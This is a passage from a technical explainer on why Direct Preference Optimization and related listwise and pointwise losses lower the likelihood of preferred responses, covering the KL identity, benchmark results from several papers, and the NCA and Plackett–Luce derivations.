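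Preventing the fall in likelihood also prevented the collapse, which is fairly strong evidence that the fall helped cause it. But the penalty also limits how far each update can move the model, and that could have stabilised training by itself.

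## The case that falling likelihood is expected and often harmless

*From r to Q*, by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, argues that the fall in likelihood is expected, whereas the three explanations so far treat it as a fault in the loss, the data or the training. One section of the paper is titled "Likelihoods should decrease when using DPO". The argument is based on a single identity and doesn't depend on similar answers or squeezing.

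### Why the average implicit reward must fall

Sample many responses from the reference model and average their implicit rewards under the trained policy. For any prompt, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

This average is the KL divergence with its sign reversed. (The penalty in the RLHF objective uses the opposite direction of KL divergence, averaging over the policy's own responses.) KL divergence is positive whenever two distributions differ, so any change to the policy, good or bad, makes the average negative.

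Even Policy 1 in the three-outcome example, which made the preferred answer A more likely, has a negative average log ratio over the reference model's samples:

$$0.5 \log \tfrac{0.60}{0.50} + 0.3 \log \tfrac{0.10}{0.30} + 0.2 \log \tfrac{0.30}{0.20} \approx -0.16$$

The argument so far applies to the reference model's own samples, but the puzzling curves in training logs are for the preferred responses. Running SFT on the preferred responses before DPO, as the original DPO paper recommended, makes the reference model's samples resemble them. The closer the match, the closer the average implicit reward of the preferred responses is to $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the trained model differs from the reference model.

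SFT trains the model to make the preferred responses as likely as possible on average. If this succeeded completely, no further change to the model could raise their average likelihood, so DPO could improve the model only by lowering it.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues compared runs with and without this SFT stage, using Pythia-2.8B and the TL;DR summaries. After SFT, the implicit rewards of both responses declined while the margin grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the average for preferred responses stayed above zero. Similarly, in a robot task using contrastive preference learning, a related method, implicit rewards rose when training skipped SFT. This is a small set of runs, but Ren and Sutherland's experiment showed a similar pattern, with probabilities falling faster after longer SFT.

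### What the identity leaves open

The identity constrains an average, so individual responses can still gain probability, as A does under Policy 1. With on-policy data, both responses in each pair come from the reference model, so the identity applies to the average over both. If the log-probability of fresh preferred responses rose by 3 on average and that of dispreferred ones fell by 5, the overall average change would be −1, which is consistent with the identity.

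By this argument, preferred responses should become less likely only if SFT has fitted the reference model closely to them. It is unclear how close that fit is in practice. On Eurus-7B, KTO and NCA kept the implicit reward of preferred responses positive and rising, so there was still room to raise their likelihood. Razin and colleagues also saw preferred responses lose probability in models that had skipped SFT, which this argument doesn't explain.

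The identity also gives the direction of the change but not its size, and it doesn't show which responses gain probability. Two policies could have the same KL divergence from the reference model even if one moved probability to excellent answers and the other moved the same amount to gibberish. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem when they wrote that DPO after SFT lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses", and that this could cause overfitting.

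### Preferred answers that ought to become less likely

There is a stronger argument for expecting a fall, and it doesn't require SFT. The formula for the ideal policy, from which DPO starts, gives the log ratio that each response should end up with:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

A response should lose probability whenever its reward is below $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is never lower than the average reward of the reference model's answers. A response can win a comparison and still have a reward below this threshold.

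Suppose the reference model gives excellent answers with probability 0.2, fair ones with probability 0.5 and poor ones with probability 0.3, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the threshold is 1.14, and the ideal policy has probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. When a fair answer is paired with a poor one, the fair answer is preferred, but it should still become less likely because the ideal policy shifts probability to excellent answers.

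Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) studied such preference pairs in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They filtered UltraFeedback to remove answers from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on the rest, either with SFT on the preferred answers or with DPO on the pairs. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
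|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating the preferred answers made both models worse, while learning from the difference between preferred and rejected answers made them slightly better. In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter model over answers from a model half that size. On a set of 11 benchmarks, the resulting model matched Tülu 3, whose developers had used much stronger models to write and judge the answers. When the preferred answers are no better than the model's own, keeping them likely is a poor goal. Benchmark scores don't show whether the preferred answers became less likely, though, so the experiment supports the reasoning behind the view that falling likelihood is often harmless more than the view itself.

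Another experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how badly this can go wrong. They used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer, to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. SFT on the three-heading answers lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81.1, and the model learned to turn almost every word into a heading. Three-heading answers like the preferred ones must therefore have become rare. The pairs were labeled by which answer had more headings, so the change was a huge improvement by that standard, though no reader would consider it one.

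Finding the ideal policy also requires information that excellent answers exist and are better than fair ones. Comparisons of fair answers with poor ones don't contain that information. If DPO moves probability to the excellent answers, it is because the model has generalised well from the pairs, and the loss does not guarantee that it will.

### One good answer among many

A prompt such as a request for advice has a huge number of good answers, and the dataset usually contains one of them. In an invented example, training lowers the preferred answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 but raises the total probability of all good answers from 0.5 to 0.8. The preferred answer's log-probability drops by 0.69 in the training log, but users get a good answer 80% of the time instead of half the time.

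The log would be identical if the good answers had fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. Someone has to sample answers from the model and judge them to tell the two cases apart.

Probability does sometimes move from the preferred answer to an equally good one, as when Llama-3-8B replaced "Yes" with "yes". For longer answers the evidence is mixed. The one-pair test in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* suggests that good answers can become more likely together, but the preferred response also became more likely, so nothing replaced it. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the faster fall in the likelihood of ChatGPT's rephrasings counts somewhat against the idea that probability moves to paraphrases. It doesn't refute the idea, because a few rephrasings by another model are a tiny sample of the possible good answers, and the trained model may have moved towards good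 answers in its own style.

### Do models get worse as the likelihood falls?

If falling likelihood were harmful in itself, models should get worse as likelihood falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using TL;DR and Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained with DPO and two related losses, each at seven values of $\beta$, and asked GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. They also measured each model's average implicit reward for the preferred responses on held-out data.

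As that reward fell, win rates rose and then dropped. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues concluded that decreasing likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and "are even necessary for improvement" in the standard procedure. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less so, because all these models came from the same procedure, in which any movement away from the starting point tends to lower the likelihood of preferred answers. The sharpness-aware method of Luo and colleagues raised both that likelihood and the win rate, so models can improve without that likelihood falling.

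With weak KL constraints, most runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of an epoch, then got worse as the policy moved further from the reference model. The usual training measurements gave little warning, since neither the loss nor the share of pairs ordered correctly was strongly related to the win rate. Some fall in likelihood can therefore accompany improvement, but a developer who waits for the loss to stop improving may stop training far too late.

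The paper also warns about where the probability goes. Its researchers built a toy task in which a small network chooses one of three actions at each step, so they could track every sequence. They ran SFT on one preferred sequence and then trained on a single preference pair. DPO and the two related losses all lowered the probability of the sequences in the pair and gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data, even though nothing in the task made those sequences good.

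### The study of likelihood over-optimisation

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on larger models and a wider range of prompts. They trained versions of Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters on two datasets, a version of UltraFeedback with 62,600 training pairs and a private collection of more than 100,000 pairs that included code, safety and tool use.

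They compared three losses, with six settings of the main hyperparameter for each:

- DPO
- IPO, which uses a squared error to aim for a fixed margin
- a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough and has an extra term to keep the preferred answer likely.

During training, they recorded the average log-probability per token of held-out preferred and dispreferred answers. To measure quality, they had the models answer 433 varied prompts and used a reward model to compare their answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other chatbots. The win probability is $\sigma(r_v - r_c)$, where $r_v$ is the reward model's score for the trained model's answer and $r_c$ is its score for the competitor's.

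Models with a higher likelihood for the preferred answers didn't reliably have a higher win probability. A curve with one bend fitted the relationship better than a straight line, with a typical error about 24% smaller for the 7B model and 26% smaller for the 35B model. This improvement is much larger than a curve's extra flexibility alone would normally give. The best models were often in the middle of the range, rather than those that combined the highest likelihood for preferred answers with the lowest for dispreferred ones. Very large gaps between the two likelihoods tended to go with worse performance, especially under DPO and IPO after about 1,000 steps.

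Answer length doesn't seem to explain this. The correlation between the preferred answers' likelihood and the length of the model's outputs was −0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger one, and neither was statistically significant.

Shi and colleagues suggest that a slightly lower likelihood of preferred answers helps a model handle new prompts by making its outputs more varied. Within each method, the models with lower likelihoods did produce more varied text. But models with higher likelihoods scored better on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, two sets of trivia-style questions that test recall of facts. A fall that is harmless or useful for open-ended chat may therefore reduce accuracy when a question has one right answer.

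They also looked for two signs that the fall had gone too far. The first is falling entropy among the ten most likely next tokens, which means the model is spreading its probability less evenly among them. Under DPO and IPO, entropy rose at first and later fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. The later phase resembles squeezing, in which probability concentrates on a few tokens. The second sign is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the model more likely to pick a token outside them and can make it switch languages in the middle of an answer. Under the hinge loss, this combined probability shrank even though entropy kept rising. Both signs reflect how the model distributes probability across possible next tokens, so they give a developer more information than the preferred answer's likelihood alone.

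The study's main weakness is that its comparisons are mostly correlational. Changing $\beta$ affects how far the whole model moves, not only the likelihood of preferred answers. The closest the study came to a direct intervention was a set of DPO runs with an added SFT term, using three values of $\beta$ and four strengths of the term. The term barely affected performance when it barely affected the likelihood of preferred answers, and when it did raise that likelihood, higher likelihood could still go with worse results. This is good evidence against maximising the likelihood of preferred answers, but it doesn't show that lowering it made the models better.

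### The downward push on unfamiliar prompts

If pushing down dispreferred answers helps training, weakening that push to protect the preferred ones could make training less effective. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* examined what each half of the DPO update contributes over a whole training run. The researchers took the finished model's answers to held-out prompts and calculated, at earlier checkpoints, whether each half of the update would make those answers more or less likely.

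For a part $\mathcal{L}$ of the loss, their score is

$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{end}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the endpoints. A positive score means that a small training step on $\mathcal{L}$ moves the model towards its final answers. Because gradients add, the scores of the upward and downward pushes sum to the score of the full DPO update.

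They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback. For held-out prompts from the same dataset, the upward push accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the downward push had no clear effect. For prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the upward push drove this movement at first, while the downward push worked against it. Later in training, the two pushes swapped roles. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar switch.

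The final answers could be bad, so moving towards them may not be an improvement. The researchers therefore also removed the downward push early in training or the upward push late in training, when each was working against the move towards the final answers. Both changes lowered the win rate. The researchers interpret the opposing push as regularisation that stops the other from going too far. A version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the upward push to the downward one had higher win rates than standard DPO on AlpacaEval, including with Llama3-8B.

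The paper suggests that the late downward push helps DPO generalise. This is plausible, but the HH-RLHF prompts call for much the same kind of help as the training prompts, so the test covers only a modest change of distribution. The test also doesn't show that the preferred answers have to lose probability for the downward push to be useful.

### What the critics concede

Razin and colleagues, whose work did the most to make displacement look dangerous, accept that it "may often be benign" in general instruction following. They reason that displacement is common, yet developers have successfully used DPO and similar methods to improve chatbots and raise benchmark scores. They also say they don't claim catastrophic displacement happens everywhere.

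Other papers are more concerned about falling likelihood. *DPO-Shift* (2025) calls displacement harmful and says it leads models to favour responses that are neither chosen nor rejected. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that a growing margin may hide poor alignment when both probabilities fall. *Gradient-Gated DPO* lists this joint fall among DPO's pathologies, and in September 2026 Chen and colleagues, who developed ComPO, still called displacement a critical issue. However, these papers all propose a remedy, and the size of the fall alone is weak evidence that one is needed.

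Razin and colleagues' concession doesn't extend to safety training or mathematics. In safety training, they found that displacement could make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In mathematics, they argue that almost any displacement is catastrophic because only a few responses are correct. That slightly overstates the problem, because a question with one correct result can have many correct solutions, and one of them can lose probability to another. Several groups have found stronger evidence of harm: DPO tends to lower scores on maths and reasoning benchmarks, which measure what the models actually answer.

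## Would listwise or pointwise losses prevent the fall?

Training on longer lists of responses adds comparisons but doesn't prevent preferred answers from becoming less likely, because the usual listwise losses, like DPO's pairwise loss, depend only on differences between scores. A pointwise loss gives each response its own target, so it can raise a preferred answer's probability again after it falls. But with badly chosen targets, it can produce a worse model than DPO does.

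### Language model training as a ranking problem

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt as a search query and the responses as the documents to rank. A response's score $s_i$ is its implicit reward, and its label $\psi_i$ is a rating of its quality between 0 and 1. With these two definitions, any loss from search ranking can train a language model.

The main experiments used T5-large, a Google model with 770 million parameters. For each prompt, the model generated eight responses after SFT, and a reward model with 11 billion parameters compared every pair. Each response's label was its average chance of winning these comparisons.

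Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, adds up the DPO loss over all pairs in the list and gives each pair a "lambda weight":

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the rank of response $i$ under the current policy's scores. The weight is large when the two labels are far apart and when swapping the responses would change the top of the list. Suppose three responses have labels 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the policy already ranks them correctly. The weights are 0.57 for best against worst, 0.24 for best against middle and 0.06 for middle against worst. Plain DPO on all pairs would weight all three pairs equally.

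The table shows how often PaLM 2, a larger Google model, preferred each trained model's answers to the answers in the dataset.

| Loss | Type | TL;DR summaries | HH-RLHF dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | pointwise | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| Sigmoid | pointwise | 49.3% | 25.7% |
| Softmax | listwise | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Hinge, all pairs | pairwise | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| DPO, all pairs | pairwise | 67.1% | 44.8% |
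| Plackett–Luce | listwise | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | listwise | 68.3% | 47.9% |

LiPO-λ did best, although on the summaries its lead over DPO was within the margin of error. Human raters favored it more clearly, choosing its summary as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO and 16% for Plackett–Luce, a listwise version of DPO. So the weighting of pairs seems to have mattered more than using a list. But win rates don't measure whether the preferred responses became less likely, and LiPO-λ does nothing to prevent that. It uses differences between scores, and its weights depend on the scores only through their order, so adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

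The pointwise losses fix the level of each score, yet they did worst. Liu and colleagues conclude that training needs comparisons, not just labels for single responses. But the targets were also unrealistic. The sigmoid loss is smallest when $\sigma(s_i) = \psi_i$, so a response that wins 75% of its comparisons has a target score of $\ln 3$. With their $\beta$ of 0.05, reaching that score would make the response $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, times more likely than under the reference model. Averaged over the reference model's own samples, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is always 1, so no policy can raise the probability of a quarter of those samples that much.

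Squared error is even worse because its target score is the label, which is positive even for bad responses. Under this target, a response that wins only 25% of its comparisons should become 148 times more likely. These results are therefore weak evidence against fixing the level in general.

### The Plackett–Luce form of DPO

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which a rater picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on:

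$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

To get the listwise form of DPO, replace each reward with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. As Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, note, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels at every stage, because it multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same amount. The loss is

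$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x)}$$

With $K = 2$ there is one fraction, and the loss is ordinary DPO.

A longer list changes how strongly training pushes each response's score up or down. At the start, when all scores are zero, a list of four gives pushes of +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08 from best to worst, while DPO on one pair gives +0.5 and −0.5. The list pushes up the second-best response as well as the best, and it pushes down the worst about twice as hard as DPO pushes down the rejected response. In both cases the pushes sum to zero. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* proves that this holds for every Plackett–Luce ranking at every point in training. It follows from translation invariance, which means that adding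 the same amount to every score doesn't change the loss.

### Why a longer list leaves the level free

Take any list of $K$ responses and let $S$ be their total probability under the current policy, with $S < 1$. Choose a positive number $a$ smaller than $1/S$. Multiply the probability of every listed response by $a$, and multiply the probability of every other response by

$$\frac{1 - aS}{1 - S}$$

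The probabilities still sum to one, so the result is a valid policy. Every listed response's score changes by the same amount, $\beta \log a$. In the Plackett–Luce loss, this multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by $a^\beta$, which cancels. The softmax loss is unchanged for the same reason. A prompt with one ranked list therefore has one free level, the common scale of the listed responses' probabilities, however long the list is.

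We can illustrate this with the earlier three-outcome example by splitting "everything else" into a response C and a remainder, each with a reference probability of 0.1. We assume that raters rank A above B above C, and that $\beta = 1$.

| | A | B | C | Remainder | Plackett–Luce loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.79 |
| Policy 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
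| Policy 4 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.928 | 0.84 |

Policy 4 is Policy 3 with $a = 0.1$. Adding C to the list made the ranking more informative but gave no reason to prefer the policy that still produces A.

Nearly complete coverage doesn't help either. If a list held 99.9% of the probability, $a$ could hardly exceed 1, so the listed responses could not all become much more likely. But $a$ could still be arbitrarily close to zero, with nearly all the probability moving to responses outside the list. $a$ must equal 1 only when $S = 1$, because then no other response can absorb the change. For real answers, coverage is negligible anyway. Eight answers of 200 tokens, each with a probability of $10^{-105}$, have a total probability of $8 \times 10^{-105}$.

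Lists that share responses also share a level, so many short, overlapping lists can in principle replace one complete list. Sampling fresh lists forever would eventually link every response to every other, as in the ideal version of DPO that Guo and colleagues analysed. But if the rankings are incomplete and show only that A beats B and that C beats D, the Plackett–Luce probability splits into two separate factors, and the prompt has two free levels.

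More elaborate listwise losses also fail to fix the overall level of the scores. In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) train on a smooth approximation of NDCG, a measure of ranking quality from web search. Their approximation sorts the scores with a softmax, in which a constant added to every score cancels out. Wu and colleagues protect training against unreliable rankings by mixing the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss with the loss for the worst possible ranking, but neither loss fixes the level.

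### What happens when models train on lists

The clearest evidence that a listwise loss can teach a model the right ranking while making the preferred answer much less likely comes from *ECHO*, by Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026). They trained Llama-2-7B with a Plackett–Luce loss on 5,383 lists about driving, each with four responses ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. On 600 unseen lists, the trained model gave its highest score to the best response 99.5% of the time. But the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by about 11 per token, so each token became roughly 58,000 times less likely on average (geometric mean). In 96% of samples, the model's output degenerated, nearly always into repetitions of the meaningless token "textt".

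Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the final hidden embeddings that was almost the same for every position, prompt and response. In four collapsing runs, adding this shift to the original model lowered the scores of preferred and dispreferred responses by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7 in an average list. Because the loss does not fix the overall level of the scores, the model could drift in the direction of this shift.

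The preferred answer's log-probability did not always fall. Across the base models with reported figures, the change ranged from −21.7 to +1.2 per token. Keeping the preferred answer likely evidently doesn't guarantee readable output, since its log-probability rose by 0.6 per token in Gemma-2-9B, yet most of that model's samples cycled through forms of the word "crash".

Unlike standard listwise DPO, Li and colleagues' loss scores a response by its average log-probability per token and has no reference model. Adding a reference model did not prevent the collapse, so its absence doesn't explain the collapse. Ordinary DPO produced the shared shift but did not collapse, even with three times the usual training. Li and colleagues attribute this to its loss, which at the usual setting stops widening the gap between responses once the gap per token is fairly small. SimPO, a pairwise method that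 also averages over tokens, did collapse in long runs. So the length of the list seems to matter less than how the loss scores each response and how strongly it keeps widening the gap.

Other recent studies of listwise training mostly measure answer quality. In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply a softmax loss to a list of answers and combine separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Their method averaged 63.3% accuracy over six benchmarks with Llama-3-8B, against 58.4% for DPO, but the gain with Qwen2-7B was only one point. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* compares its list loss with DPO trained on the same comparisons as separate pairs. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, Qwen3-0.6B passed every test on 44.7% of problems with the list loss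 and 39.7% with DPO. On a test of following several instructions at once, a larger model scored 61.3% with the list loss and 61.0% with DPO. These results suggest that lists can be useful, but they don't measure the probability of the preferred answers.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, measured the log-probability of preferred answers, and their result looks encouraging. They used lambda weights to train models in five languages on lists of four answers: a good and a bad answer in the target language, and the English versions of both. On held-out data, Llama-3-8B gave the preferred answers a higher log-probability after this training than after SFT followed by DPO. But their loss also contains an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the top-ranked answer, so the gain can't be attributed to the list loss alone. A pairwise method in the same comparison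 also had an SFT term and barely changed this log-probability, which hints that the term doesn't fully explain the gain. That method used different pairs, though, and a run with the list loss alone would be a much better test.

### InfoNCA and NCA

Chen and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because their two losses use the same data and the same ratings. Suppose response $y_i$ has a numerical rating $R_i$, for example a score out of ten from GPT-4. Both losses turn the ratings into weights that sum to one:

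$$w_i = \frac{e^{R_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{R_j/\alpha}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how much weight goes to the highest-rated response. InfoNCA, the relative loss, trains the policy to identify the best response in a list:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log \frac{e^{r_\theta(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{r_\theta(y_j)}}$$

This is the loss that becomes DPO with two responses and all the weight on the better one. Its optimum is $r_\theta(y) = R(y)/\alpha + C(x)$, where $C(x)$ can be any number for each prompt. NCA, the absolute loss, has no such constant:

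$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[ w_i \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_i)\big) + \tfrac{1}{K} \log \sigma\big(-r_\theta(y_i)\big) \Big]$$

NCA learns to classify whether a single response came from the ideal policy or the reference model. The first term of its loss raises the response's implicit reward, and the second lowers it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a target reward of $\ln(K w_i)$, where $K$ is the number of responses and $w_i$ is the weight on response $i$. The target is positive whenever a response has more than an equal share of the weight. The highest-rated response always has at least an equal share, so its target is never negative. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give targets of 0.47, 0.18, −0.22 and −0.92.

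### Where NCA puts the preferred answer

For a single pair with all the weight on the preferred response, the NCA loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_+) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-r_+) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-r_-)$$

where $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses. At the minimum, the upward and downward pushes on the preferred response are equal:

$$1 - \sigma(r_+) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(r_+) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma(r_+) = \tfrac{2}{3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_+ = \ln 2$$

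Since $r_+$ is $\beta$ times the log ratio, the preferred response should end up $2^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference model, or 1,024 times as likely for $\beta = 0.1$. The dispreferred response has no finite target, because its loss term keeps shrinking as $r_-$ falls, though by less and less.

The table compares the push on each implicit reward under the two losses.

| $r_+$ and $r_-$ | DPO, preferred | DPO, dispreferred | NCA, preferred | NCA, dispreferred |
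|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| −1 and −3 | +0.12 | −0.12 | +0.60 | −0.02 |
| −5 and −7 | +0.12 | −0.12 | +0.99 | −0.0005 |
| 3 and 1 | +0.12 | −0.12 | −0.43 | −0.37 |

In the last three rows the margin is 2, so DPO treats them the same. NCA pushes the preferred response up harder the further its likelihood has fallen, and it barely pushes down a dispreferred response that is already unlikely. If both responses have become too likely, NCA pushes both down.

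In the first row, however, the two losses push in the same direction, and NCA's first step is half as large as DPO's. So if shared weights make the preferred response less likely on the first step under DPO, they also do so under NCA. This happens in the earlier example of gradient entanglement, where the squared gradient lengths were 4 and 16 and the inner product was 6. If those gradients stayed fixed, the preferred response's implicit reward under NCA would dip to about −0.06 and then climb towards $\ln 2$, while under DPO it would keep falling throughout training. A real network's gradients change, and other examples can interfere, so NCA's target pulls the reward back up but doesn't guarantee that it recovers.

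The target can also be impossible to reach. For example, a one-word answer with a probability of 0.99 can't become 1,024 times more likely. Chen and colleagues derived NCA with $\beta = 1$, where the targets are consistent with probabilities that sum to one, but their experiments used values of 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the target for one pair is a factor of about $10^{30}$. This is possible for a long answer that started at $10^{-105}$, but not for a large share of the reference model's typical answers. In practice, the target mainly serves to keep the preferred answer's probability from falling.

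### The 2024 experiments

Chen and colleagues found that the likelihood of the preferred responses fell during training under DPO and InfoNCA but rose under NCA, both with pairs and with rated lists. InfoNCA, the list version of DPO's relative loss, behaved like DPO, as the algebra suggests, while NCA's absolute loss reversed the trend.

The effects on chat quality were smaller. The experiment used UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, and kept the highest-rated response while varying how many of the others were included. The table gives Mistral-7B's scores on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4. MT-bench scores run from 0 to 100 here.

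| Responses per prompt | MT-bench, InfoNCA | MT-bench, NCA | AlpacaEval, InfoNCA | AlpacaEval, NCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 3 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 92.4 | 90.3 | 83.5 |

Going from two responses to four raised the average by 1.6 points. InfoNCA, whose preferred likelihood falls, scored at least as well as NCA in five of the six comparisons in the table. With two responses, InfoNCA is nearly the same as DPO, so DPO did about as well as NCA as long as the task was ordinary chat.

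The fine detail of the ratings probably also contributed little to the gains. At the default $\alpha$ of 0.01, a one-point difference in rating gives the better response practically all the weight. The longer lists mainly added more responses to push down. Training DPO on the same lists, split into pairs, had mixed effects. Pairing the best response with each of the others gave 72.2 on MT-bench and 91.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 73.4 and 90.6 for plain DPO.

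The difference was much larger on reasoning tasks. For these, Chen and colleagues trained on pairs from UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, a dataset of worked solutions to maths, coding and logic problems. They started from Mixtral-8x7B after SFT on UltraInteract's preferred solutions.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 75.6 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
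| LeetCode (coding) | 16.7 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| GSM-Plus (maths) | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| MATH | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| TheoremQA (maths) | 25.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv (maths) | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| Average | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

DPO made the model worse on average, and NCA made it slightly better. About three quarters of the gap between their averages comes from SVAMP, ASDiv and HumanEval. The smaller Mistral-7B started from a much lower average of 24.5. DPO raised it to 25.5 and NCA to 35.7, although DPO scored higher on BBH and HumanEval.

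Chen and colleagues suggest that NCA suits reasoning because good answers are rare there and the preferred response is often correct, so staying close to it helps. They think DPO may suit tasks such as summarisation and role-play, where the preferred response is only better than the rejected one and the model has to generalise beyond it. This fits the evidence that falling likelihood is often harmless in chat, and is a sensible guide to which loss to try first.

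But the experiment doesn't show that the likelihood of the preferred answers caused the difference in scores, because switching from DPO to NCA changes several things at once. As the table of pushes shows, NCA also stops pushing down dispreferred answers once they are unlikely, which should reduce the squeezing effect whatever happens to the preferred ones. On UltraFeedback, the NCA model also stayed closer to its reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.39 against 0.53 for DPO. Both losses used $\beta = 0.1$ and one epoch in the reasoning runs, and Chen and colleagues found elsewhere that DPO is more sensitive to such settings, so a better-tuned DPO run might have closed part of the gap. To isolate the effect of likelihood, an experiment would have to vary it while holding the downward push and the distance from the reference model fixed.

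Another of their tests shows that an absolute loss needs a sensible baseline. When they removed the reference model from the score and used $\beta \log \pi_\theta$ alone, NCA's MT-bench score on UltraFeedback fell from 75.2 to 58.2, below the model's 64.5 before preference tuning. InfoNCA's fell further, from 76.3 to 46.5, so measuring each answer against its own starting probability seems to matter for both losses.

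### Lists with an absolute level

A loss can use a full ranking and still determine the level of each response's probability. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) proposes a family of losses that score each response separately, with weights that depend on its rank. A response in the middle of the list counts as a winner against those below it and a loser against those above it.

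In the version based on reverse KL divergence, a response with implicit reward $r$ adds $B e^{-r} + A r$ to the loss, where $B$ is its weight as a winner and $A$ its weight as a loser. This term is smallest at $r = \ln(B/A)$, which is the response's target reward. With the paper's weights and five responses, the targets for the second, third and fourth are about 2.0, 0.4 and −1.1. The loss keeps pushing the top response's reward up and the bottom one's down, without limit. If the top response's reward falls, the upward push on it grows exponentially, so this version should resist displacement at least as strongly as NCA.

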